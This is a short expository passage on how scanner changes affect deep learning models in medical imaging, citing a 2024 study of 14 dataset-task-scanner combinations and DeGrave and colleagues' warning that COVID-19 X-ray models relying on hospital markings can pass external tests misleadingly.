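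Changing the scanner sometimes does little harm to a model's performance. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner, and found that performance fell in all but three. The losses were greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The paper suggests that the scanner's settings affect CT images less. These results don't show that the models relied on scanner-specific cues.

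The COVID-19 models are a more worrying case because good test results can be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the same shortcut may also work at an outside hospital. If that hospital also puts a particular marking mainly on the X-rays of infected patients, a model that relies on the marking will pass the external test. The errors will appear only at a hospital that uses the marking differently.
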